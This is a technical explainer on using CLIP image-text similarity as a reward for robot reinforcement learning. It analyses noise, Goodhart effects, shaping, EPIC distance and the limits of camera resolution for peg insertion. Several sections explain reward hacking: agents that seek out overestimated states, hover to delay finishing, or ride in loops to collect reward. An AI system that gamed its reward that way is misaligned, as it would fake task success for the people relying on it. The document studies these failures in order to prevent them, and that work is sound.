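# Rewards from CLIP-style image-text similarity in reinforcement learning: noise, coarseness and failure on fine manipulation

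## How image-text similarity becomes a reward

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI published it in 2021 as a general tool for recognising what a picture shows. Researchers have since used it to produce rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Someone writes a sentence describing the finished task, a camera films the robot, and CLIP's score for the current image against that sentence becomes the reward. This avoids having to write code that defines "the drawer is closed" in terms of positions and distances.

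The method takes little effort to apply and in principle covers any task that can be described in a sentence, but its rewards are imprecise. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls them "fuzzy" because they capture the rough meaning of a scene but get some of the details wrong. The rough meaning may be enough for closing a drawer, but it usually isn't for pushing a peg into a tight hole, where a millimetre or a change in contact force separates success from failure.

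### States, actions and rewards

At each time step in a reinforcement-learning problem, the environment is in some state. For a robot arm, the state is the positions and velocities of its joints and of the objects around it. The agent (the program that controls the arm) picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Often the agent cannot access the state directly and works from an observation of it, such as a camera image. The agent chooses actions using a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

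One run from start to finish is an episode, and what the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards in it:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward fifty steps ahead is worth about 8 per cent of an immediate one.

The simplest reward for a robot task is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. This is easy to interpret but sparse. An untrained arm moving at random will almost never put a peg into a hole, and the reward is 0 for every failed episode, even if the peg came within a millimetre of the hole. A dense reward gives graded feedback at every step, so the agent can tell a near miss from an attempt that never came close.

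Dense rewards are hard to write by hand. In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a robot learning to lift an object. A useful reward would grow with the object's height above the ground, but computing that height requires the true state, which is available in a simulator but not from a camera. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) observe that many of reinforcement learning's biggest successes came in tasks that already had a clear reward, such as winning a game or raising a score. A goal like building a house is difficult to express in code even when every variable of the simulation is available.

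Rewards based on measurable quantities can also mislead. If the reward for peg insertion is the closeness of the peg's tip to the bottom of the hole, a peg jammed against the rim scores better than one hovering correctly above the opening, even though the second is better placed to go in. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) notes that hand-written rewards are prone to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward without doing the intended task. The other established approach, learning the reward from large amounts of human feedback, is expensive. These problems make a model that already connects pictures with language appealing.

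### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover a broad range of visual concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query.

The model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of dimensions. These vectors are called embeddings. The similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

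Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. N images and N texts allow N × N pairings, of which N are real. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion possible pairings and 32,768 correct ones. The training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others. For image i the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

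$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where c_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and text j. The fraction is a softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is therefore small when the image's own caption takes nearly all the probability. A second loss of the same form starts from each text and looks for its image, and training minimises the average of the two.

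The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax responds to differences in similarity. Dividing by τ is the same as multiplying by 1/τ, the logit scale. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, a scale of about 14, and learned it during training. They capped the scale at 100 because higher values made training unstable.

The first attempt at CLIP was a network that predicted each image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted which words the caption contained but not their order. Training the baseline to pick out the matching caption from a batch instead made it another four times more efficient. Matching is easier than predicting the exact words because people describe the same picture in so many ways.

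CLIP-style encoders lower their training loss by separating images whose captions differ, which probably matters for robots. Few web captions record whether a peg sticks out of its hole by two millimetres, so training does little to separate an image of that peg from an image of one that sits flush.

A pretrained CLIP model can classify images zero-shot, meaning without further training or examples from the task. One embeds the image and a sentence for each class, then picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. Radford and colleagues found that a template such as "A photo of a {label}" often works better than the class name alone, since texts in the training data are usually full sentences.

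### From a score to a training signal

Replace the class name with a task description and the photograph with a view of the robot, and the similarity can serve as a reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define it in its plainest form. With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder, l for the task description and ψ(s) for the image of state s, the reward is

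$$R(s) = \frac{g(l) \cdot f(\psi(s))}{\lVert g(l) \rVert \, \lVert f(\psi(s)) \rVert}$$

"Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" uses short task descriptions, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" to make a simulated humanoid kneel. This wording describes a state rather than giving a command, which suits a model that learned from captions. Baumli and colleagues compared several templates for a task of opening apps on a phone and got better agents from descriptions of the resulting screen than from phrases beginning with "open". They suspect that action verbs help less because of the kind of captions CLIP was trained on.

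Before training starts, the text encoder embeds the description once, and the program stores the resulting vector because the description doesn't change. The policy then chooses an action, the simulator carries it out, and the program saves the transition (the old state, the action and the new state) in a buffer without a reward. When the buffer holds enough transitions, the program passes their rendered images through the image encoder in one batch. Each transition's reward is the cosine similarity between its image vector and the stored text vector. The program then moves the transitions with their rewards to a second buffer, from which the learning algorithm samples.

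The rest of the procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning. For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which learns from stored transitions to estimate each action's return and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Each run took 10 million steps. To compute rewards fast enough, they ran the image encoder on 3,200 images at a time and spread the rendering and encoding over four graphics processors.

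The encoder's weights do not change while the agent learns, so identical images always earn identical rewards. When researchers call the reward noisy, they mean that it deviates from real progress on the task. The agent cannot average this error away by revisiting the same state.

The policy and the reward can also use different inputs. In the main experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Sontakke and colleagues, the policy receives the simulator's exact state, while the reward is computed from pixels. Such a policy could in principle position a gripper very finely, but the reward it learns from is coarse.

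Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's scores for images and texts fall in a much narrower band. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses the similarity to grade image captions, reports no negative values in any of four collections of images and texts. A footnote from the same work, reproduced in *Faster Diffusion* (2023), gives the usual range as roughly 0 to 0.4. These figures come from one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and others may differ. A good match often scores only a few hundredths higher than a mediocre one, and the agent has to learn from differences of that size.

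### Similarity alone, or added to the task reward

Rocamonde and colleagues use the similarity as the only reward, so training needs no success signal from the environment. An optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, removes parts of the image embedding that are irrelevant to the task.

Because the similarity reward is practically always positive, episode length needs some care. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Any positive reward would then teach an agent to balance, whatever the images looked like, because keeping the pole up prolongs the episode and adds to the total reward. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending for this reason. When a task ends on success, a positive reward can instead teach the agent to delay finishing. At 0.25 per step, without discounting, a robot that finishes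 after 40 steps receives a total of 10, while one that stays beside the goal for 100 steps receives 25. Episodes of fixed length remove both distortions, since a constant added to every step then raises all returns equally.

If the environment can report success, the similarity can instead fill the silence before the first success. Fu and colleagues write the combined reward as

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho \cdot r_t^{\text{sim}}$$

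where the first term is the sparse task reward and the weight ρ sets how much the similarity counts. They credit the formula to the papers by Rocamonde and by Baumli and their colleagues, although both of those groups trained without any task reward.

Fu and colleagues weight the similarity by ρ = 0.05. If one arm position scores 0.02 higher than another, its weighted advantage is 0.001 per step, so a robot would have to hold the higher-scoring position for a thousand steps to gain as much as it would from a single success. The task reward therefore dominates once the agent has found it. Until then, every task reward is zero and only the similarity guides exploration, however small its weight. In a comparison on two simulated tasks, large values of ρ usually performed poorly because the inaccurate similarity distracted the agent from the task reward, while small values could make learning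 slower or less consistent.

### A yes-or-no reward from competing texts

Baumli and colleagues turn the similarity into a decision. They compare the image with the goal text and also with a set of negative texts, which describe other goals, and apply a softmax to the results. With l for the goal text and the sum running over the goal and the negatives, the probability that observation o shows the goal is

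$$p = \frac{\exp(f(o) \cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(f(o) \cdot g(l')/\tau)}$$

The dot products here stand for cosine similarities. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the reward is 1 or time runs out.

Baumli and colleagues sample the negatives at random from the environment's tasks and keep them fixed throughout training. If the negatives were resampled at every step, the same image could get a reward of 1 at one step and 0 at another.

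The softmax turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.26 to the goal text and 0.24 to a single negative. With a logit scale of 100, these become 26 and 24, and the goal text receives a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. This scale is realistic, since the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives the model's output as the cosine similarity times 100. The page also includes a real example, in which CLIP gives a picture of a diagram a probability of 99.3 per cent for "a diagram" and 0.4 per cent for "a dog". These probabilities imply that the two similarities differ by only about 0.055.

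Small changes to the invented example alter the outcome. The last column assumes a threshold of 0.8.

| Similarity to goal text | Negative texts | Logit scale | Probability of goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | one at 0.24 | 100 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.25 | one at 0.24 | 100 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.26 | nine at 0.24 | 100 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.26 | one at 0.24 | 14.3 | 0.57 | 0 |

A shadow or a different camera angle might shift one similarity by 0.01, which is enough to flip the reward. A longer list of negatives also flips it, even though the image and its match with the goal text haven't changed.

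The comparison has an advantage over the raw score because anything that raises the similarity to all the texts equally, such as the presence of a robot in the picture, cancels out. But how informative the probability is depends on the negative texts. If the negatives for a peg task mention drawers and windows, an image of a peg lying next to the hole may still give the goal text a high probability. To catch that error, someone would have to add a text describing it, and CLIP would have to match the image to the correct description.

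A low threshold β produces more false positives (rewards for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction), while a high β produces more false negatives (rewards withheld from behaviour that does). False positives are a particular problem because they also end the episode before the agent can complete the task. Thresholding also removes the graded feedback that made similarity attractive as a reward. The resulting reward is sparse, but it does not require access to the simulator's state.

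### One score for a whole video

A single image cannot show whether a drawer is opening or closing, so Sontakke and colleagues score the entire episode. They record 128 frames, keep 32 of them and pass the resulting clip through S3D, a model that embeds videos and texts in a common space. S3D was trained on instructional clips of people doing everyday activities, none of which showed robot manipulation. The agent receives zero reward at every step except the last, when it receives the dot product of the video and task embeddings, which is not rescaled into a cosine similarity.

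The task embedding can come from a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer" or from a video demonstration, possibly by a human in a different room. The score has degrees, unlike a yes-or-no reward, but it arrives once per episode, so the learning algorithm has to infer which of the 128 actions contributed to it. The clip keeps 32 of the 128 frames, or every fourth one on average. Closing a drawer takes longer than four steps, but a peg that catches on a rim for two or three steps may not show up in the clip.

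### A picture as the goal

The goal can also be an image. Cui and colleagues embed a picture of the desired outcome and reward the agent for making its own view resemble it. Because a goal image needs no text encoder, they could test two purely visual networks alongside CLIP. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with several levels of decision-making, defines the reward the same way for image and language goals, as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the goal and the current observation.

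A picture can specify details that a sentence leaves open, such as how far a door should stand ajar. But a photograph from the robot's own scene usually requires a person to do the task first, which is much of what the method is meant to avoid. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried pictures from the internet and hand-drawn sketches, where the kitchen, the lighting and the microwave all differ from the robot's.

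To reduce the influence of such differences they compare changes. The user supplies a picture of the starting situation as well as one of the outcome, say a closed microwave and an open one, and the reward becomes

$$\cos\big(f(o_t) - f(o_0),\; f(g_{\text{end}}) - f(g_{\text{start}})\big)$$

where o₀ is the robot's first view, o_t its current one, and the two g's are the user's pictures. The subtraction removes much of what stays constant in each scene. What is left should reflect the opening of the door, provided that the encoder represents "opening" in a similar direction for both microwaves.

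### Two kinds of model under one name

Papers in this field often use the term "VLM rewards", after vision-language model, to cover two quite different kinds of model. Rocamonde and colleagues define a vision-language model as any model that can process both language and images, and their general reward formula allows for one that conducts a dialogue. CLIP cannot do this because it outputs a similarity score and no text.

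A generative vision-language model takes images and text and writes an answer. One can ask it whether a robot has closed a drawer and convert the reply into a reward. Baumli and colleagues mention an early example, SuccessVQA, whose developers retrained the generative model Flamingo to answer whether a task had succeeded.

The difference affects how much detail can reach the reward. CLIP combines the image and the instruction only in the final dot product. Its image encoder compresses the camera view into one vector without access to the instruction, so that vector must already contain any detail an instruction might depend on, such as the gap between a peg and its hole. If the encoder has dropped that gap, rewording the instruction can't recover it. A generative model can combine the question with the image while it computes its answer, and may pick out details that matter for that question.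 Its judgements can also be wrong, but for different reasons, so a failure of one kind of model is little evidence about the other.

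## What theory predicts about an inaccurate reward

How well reinforcement learning tolerates an error in the reward depends heavily on whether the error changes each time the agent visits a state or stays the same.

### Random and systematic error

*Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes tests of both random and systematic reward error. The random test adds a new random number with mean zero to the reward at every query, so the same action earns a different reward each time. The systematic test adds a fixed bump that raises the reward for one region of actions on every query.

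Random error averages out. If it has a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 400 visits will typically be off by 0.001. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves this for REINFORCE, an early algorithm that runs the policy for several episodes and makes the actions from high-return episodes more likely. If the noise at each step is independent with mean zero, the updates still point in the right direction on average, but they vary more, so the agent needs more episodes.

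A systematic error doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose the agent receives the true reward R plus a fixed error e(s) that depends on the state. Writing J for the expected return of a policy π, the agent maximises

$$J_{R+e}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) + J_e(\pi)$$

With more experience, the agent estimates the sum of its rewards more accurately, including the part that comes from errors in the reward, and so becomes better at collecting that part.

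A frozen CLIP encoder always gives the same image the same score, so its error is mostly systematic. Changes in lighting or object positions between episodes add some random error, which can average out.

### Why training finds the overestimates

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 camera views match an instruction equally well, and that CLIP's errors on them follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest-scoring view will typically score about 0.032 too high, and an agent that maximises similarity will seek out that view, even though the reward is correct on average. With a million views, the expected error of the highest-scoring one rises to about 0.049. Scores that are too low do little harm, because the agent avoids those views, unless they lie on the way to the goal.

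Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when people start optimising it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens with an inaccurate reward. It describes each policy by a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected return is the dot product of this list with the list of rewards. The possible lists form a shape with flat faces and corners, and some corner always has the highest return. If a proxy reward points in roughly the same direction as the true reward, training on the proxy raises both returns at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can only move along that face, and the proxy may then lead it to a corner where the true return is lower.

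Karwowski and colleagues used small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, to measure how often optimising an inaccurate reward eventually lowers the true return. They drew pairs of random reward functions, blended each pair into a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies, and optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true return ended below an earlier peak. That figure counts drops of any size, and the proxies had random errors rather than an image encoder's, so it isn't an estimate of how often CLIP rewards fail. But the experiments do show that a proxy can help early in training and do harm later.

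### Why hovering can pay

Even a similarity reward that ranks every state correctly can make delay pay, and adding a task reward for success doesn't always prevent this. Consider an illustrative robot holding a peg just above its hole. The discount factor is 0.99, the similarity is 0.25 and its weight is 0.05, the value Fu and colleagues use. Inserting the peg ends the episode with a reward of 1. Each step of hovering earns 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so hovering for ever earns

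$$0.0125 + 0.99 \times 0.0125 + 0.99^2 \times 0.0125 + \dots = \frac{0.0125}{1 - 0.99} = 1.25$$

Hovering forever earns 1.25, which is more than the 1 for inserting the peg at once. If the robot hovers for n steps and then inserts the peg, it earns 1.25 − 0.25 × 0.99ⁿ (leaving out any similarity on the final step), which grows with every step of delay. A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to delay, because the best plan would then be to hover until the last moment and insert the peg, at the risk of running out of time.

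An agent earns more by hovering forever than by finishing at once whenever the weighted similarity exceeds 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.95, hovering would earn only 0.25 in total, and the problem would disappear. The discount factor and the weight can matter as much here as the encoder's accuracy.

Fixed-length episodes help too. In MountainCar, a standard task of driving a car up a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues also made the goal an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave, so a successful agent keeps receiving the goal's similarity score as reward. However, hovering can still yield a higher total reward if the view of the hovering peg scores higher than the view of the inserted one.

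### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. It starts from a potential Φ(s), a number attached to each state, which here could be the weighted similarity. Rather than paying the potential itself at every step, one pays its discounted change:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

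Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. The last potential goes to zero if the episode never ends, and the designer sets it to zero if the episode does end. The agent doesn't control the starting state, so all policies' returns from a given start shift by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking stays the same.

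In the hovering example, Φ is 0.0125 above the hole. A step of hovering now gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.0125 − 0.0125 = −0.000125, and hovering forever gives a return of −0.0125. Inserting the peg at once gives a return of 1 − 0.0125 = 0.9875. The difference is exactly 1, the same as without any similarity reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling all rewards. They trace some well-known failures to such additions. In a 1998 case, researchers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

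The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long it takes to find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential to set the agent's initial estimates of future return. If CLIP scores a jammed peg higher than a well-aligned one, the agent starts with too high an estimate for jamming and has to correct it through experience. With a sparse task reward, it may run out of training time before it sees a success.

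Shaping also requires a separate task reward. If similarity is the only reward, as in the experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues, converting it to a shaping term gives every policy the same return from a given starting state, so there is nothing to learn.

Shaping with a sensible potential does not always help either. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) added shaping to soft actor-critic on simulated robots. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, the algorithm struggled to learn with or without shaping. Overall, it did worse with shaping than with the original reward, which they attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards.

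### EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance that compares two reward functions directly, without the need to train an agent, which takes a lot of computation. The distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, because it ignores shaping, constant shifts and positive rescaling, none of which changes the best policy in the paper's setting.

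The calculation first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and the expectation averages over them. If someone adds shaping to R, the changes to the terms cancel. One then takes the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, known as the coverage distribution:

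$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \operatorname{corr}\big(C(R_1), C(R_2)\big)}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Rocamonde and colleagues show that this becomes much simpler for goal-based tasks, where the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. If both rewards depend only on the state reached, the canonical form just subtracts a constant, which has no effect on the correlation. The correlation is then

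$$\operatorname{corr} = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,\big(m_{\text{goal}} - m_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where p is the share of goal states in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the similarity over the whole sample, and the two m's are the mean similarities of goal and non-goal states. In other words, it measures how well CLIP separates the two groups.

In an invented example, a fifth of the images show the goal, the means are 0.26 and 0.24, and σ is 0.02. The correlation is then 0.4 and the EPIC distance is 0.55. If only one image in a hundred shows the goal, the same gap and spread give a correlation of 0.10 and a distance of 0.67. EPIC values are therefore hard to compare across sets of images.

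*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the general method's canonical form can require evaluating a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the reward may be inaccurate. The simplified form avoids this problem because a reward that depends on a single image needs no such artificial transitions.

A low EPIC distance does come with a guarantee. Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent optimises R₂ perfectly, its loss of return under the true reward R₁ is at most

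$$\frac{16K\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

Here ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its share of the sample is at least its probability under either reward's optimal policy at any time step. If the sample omits a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite K works and there is no guarantee. The bound is also loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) alone is 1,600, so the bound is usually informative only when the distance is very small.

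Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show that a poor sample of transitions can make a bad reward look accurate. In a maze where a point has to move around a wall, Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on transitions from random movement. A learned reward had a larger distance on the same sample, 0.036, but produced a nearly expert agent with a return of −5.5, while the agent trained on Mirage got −30.4. When the sample also included an expert's movements, which led past the wall, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

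The same thing could happen with CLIP if the recorded images leave out the odd positions that a trained agent exploits. The correlation compares averages, but an agent looks for the highest score, which may belong to a rare non-goal state. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the quality of the best policy for the CLIP reward "depends entirely" on the correlation.

A low EPIC distance can't rule out hovering either, because EPIC ignores constant shifts in the reward, and these change the best policy when success ends the episode. A high distance doesn't prove that training will fail. If the similarity varies widely among non-goal states but peaks at the goal, the correlation may be low even though the agent learns to reach it.

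### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. They build on the theory of Cheng and colleagues, in which the agent receives a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return V*(s) obtainable from state s. The agent then trains with a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

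$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At low values the agent relies on the guess and looks less far ahead, and at 1 the guess has no effect.

Cheng and colleagues split the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return into two parts. Regret comes from solving the modified problem imperfectly, and bias comes from solving that problem instead of the original. They prove that the bias is at most (1 − λ)γ(U + O), where

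$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t \ge 1} (\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big], \qquad O = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big]$$

U adds up, along the optimal path, how far the guess falls short of V*. O adds up, along the agent's path, how far the guess exceeds Ṽ*, the best return in the modified problem.

Huang and colleagues' argument depends on a pessimism condition, which requires every state to have at least one action for which r + γE[h(s′)] is at least h(s). If this holds, the guess h never exceeds Ṽ*, so O is zero or negative and U alone limits the bias.

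Suppose CLIP gives a high score for an instruction that the agent hasn't carried out. The agent will have to go back and do it, so it is further from the goal than the score indicates, and h(s) is greater than V*(s). If the guesses for the next states are not too high, r + γE[h(s′)] is at most V*(s), and therefore less than h(s), for every action, so the condition fails. O can then become positive, and it may keep growing if the agent is drawn towards more states with inflated guesses. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives raise the upper bound on the performance gap, while false negatives don't change it.

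The second half of that conclusion doesn't hold in general. U grows whenever the guess decreases along the optimal path, and an underestimate can also break the pessimism condition. For example, a peg might be two steps from full insertion, with only one way forward and a reward of 1 for the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true values of the current and next states are 0.99 and 1. If the guess is correct for the current state but 0 for the next, because CLIP misses the progress, the condition requires 0.99 × 0 to be at least 0.99. This is false, even though no guess is too high. A guess of zero everywhere would satisfy the condition, but CLIP's errors are more likely to vary from state to state.

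Cheng and colleagues give an example of a harmful underestimate. In a chain of ten states where the best policy always moves right, they used the value of a short-sighted policy as the guess. This guess is never too high, because no policy can be worth more than the best one, yet with λ = 0.5 the agent failed to find the best policy. The value of a random policy worked better, despite being even lower at the starting state, because it followed the same trend as V*. They also prove that adding the same constant to every guess changes neither regret nor bias, so only the relative values of states matter in their setting, where episodes don't end early.

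Another part of Huang and colleagues' theory implies that missed rewards slow early learning. They model this stage as a random search whose duration grows with the square of the distance to cover. Rewards for intermediate steps divide that distance, so searching five equal stretches takes a fifth as long as one undivided search. If CLIP fails to reward one intermediate step, two stretches merge into one of double length, which takes twice as long to search as the two did separately.

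False positives can raise the upper bound on the performance gap without widening the gap itself. In the sparse tasks that Huang and colleagues consider, the total task reward is at most 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 however high the bound goes. They describe the link between a smaller bound and faster learning as an intuition and do not prove it.

The theory also doesn't match the method. The paper's appendix constructs the heuristic by multiplying V* by a factor between 0 and 1, so the heuristic cannot exceed V*. This rules out the overestimates that the theorem is about.

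The training algorithm also keeps the full discount factor γ, although the theory requires λγ. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, staying forever in a state with guess h earns 0.98h under the smaller discount factor but 49.5h under the full one. In the experiments, a cap on the similarity reward for each instruction limits this effect.

Huang and colleagues also assume that one can tell from the state whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction. This holds for "insert the peg", since a fully inserted peg is an identifiable state, but not for "insert the peg without scraping the rim", because a careful run and a careless one can end in the same position. They acknowledge that some readers may find the assumption strong, and that their long tasks with very sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives. Their experiments with injected errors give better evidence than their theorem does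 that false positives do more damage than false negatives.

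## What the encoder can resolve in a close manipulation scene

A difference between two robot states can affect a similarity reward only if the camera records it, the resized image preserves it, and the encoder keeps it in a form that can be matched to a sentence. When a peg is over a hole, detail can be lost at each stage.

### Pixels and patches

Many CLIP models take square images 224 pixels wide. Suppose the camera's view is 1 m across at the distance of the hole. Each pixel then covers about 4.5 mm. A peg 10 mm thick is a little over two pixels wide, and a misalignment of 0.5 mm is about a ninth of a pixel.

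The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. The number at the end of the model's name is the patch width in pixels. ViT-B/32 therefore divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each patch covers about 143 mm of the scene. The peg, the hole and much of the gripper can fit inside one patch. ViT-L/14 has smaller patches, which cover about 63 mm.

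A shift smaller than a pixel still changes the brightness of the pixels along the peg's edges, by about a ninth of the contrast between the peg and its background. If the peg is 50 mm long and differs from its background by 90 brightness levels out of 255, about twenty of the image's 50,176 pixels change by 10 levels, which a faint shadow could also cause.

| View and input | One pixel | One patch | 0.5 mm misalignment |
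|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 | 4.5 mm | 143 mm | 0.11 pixels |
| 1 m, 224 pixels, ViT-L/14 | 4.5 mm | 63 mm | 0.11 pixels |
| 1 m, 336 pixels, ViT-L/14 | 3.0 mm | 42 mm | 0.17 pixels |
| 10 cm, 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 | 0.45 mm | 14 mm | 1.1 pixels |
| 10 cm, 224 pixels, ViT-L/14 | 0.45 mm | 6.3 mm | 1.1 pixels |

The last two rows describe a camera on the robot's wrist with a view 10 cm wide. The misalignment appears ten times as large in this view, but the background changes whenever the arm moves, which can alter the similarity for reasons unrelated to the task.

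Cropping the image from a fixed camera brings a similar gain if the original resolution is high enough. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.52 mm of the 1 m view, so a crop 224 pixels wide covers about 117 mm without losing detail. In an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.6 mm, and enlarging a crop can't restore detail the camera didn't record. The crop also has to contain the hole, so the system needs to know roughly where the hole is.

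Higher input resolution avoids that requirement but takes much more compute. Covering the whole metre at half a millimetre per pixel would take a square image 2,000 pixels wide, which has about 20,000 patches, each 14 pixels wide, instead of 256. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) gives the same quadratic rule for generative models, where making a target *a* times wider in the model's input takes at least *a*² times as many visual tokens.

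*Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested magnification on 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Splitting the photographs into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. These are generative models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to CLIP.

Standard preprocessing can also crop the hole out of the image. It scales the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. For a 640 × 480 camera image, this discards an eighth of the width on each side.

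### Hidden contacts and forces

During insertion, the gripper's fingers surround the peg and the peg covers the hole. An overhead camera records mostly the back of the gripper, and a side camera no longer shows the peg's tip as the tip enters the hole. Adding a second camera may show the contact, but the reward then needs a rule for combining two scores.

A single camera is also poor at measuring movement towards or away from it. If the 10 mm peg moves 5 mm along the line of sight of a camera 1 m away, its image changes in size by about 0.5 per cent, or about a hundredth of a pixel.

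Forces barely change the image. Suppose a robot presses a peg against the rim of a hole with an extra 10 newtons. If the arm and the parts yield by 1 mm for every 50 newtons, the peg moves 0.2 mm, or about a twentieth of a pixel in the 1 m view. A gentle touch and a damaging push would then produce almost the same image and probably earn almost the same reward. Friction is invisible until something moves, and a single frame can't show slip because slip is a movement. Force and touch sensors can supply this information.

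### One vector for the whole view

After several layers in which the patches exchange information, the encoder merges them into one vector, a step called pooling. Some encoders average the patches. Others use a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches, weighting some more than others. The arm, table and background fill most of a typical robot image, so a change at the contact point may alter the pooled vector very little.

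One can put a limit on its effect. If two images have unit vectors u and v, and the instruction has unit vector t, their rewards differ by

$$|t \cdot (u - v)| \le \lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u, v)}$$

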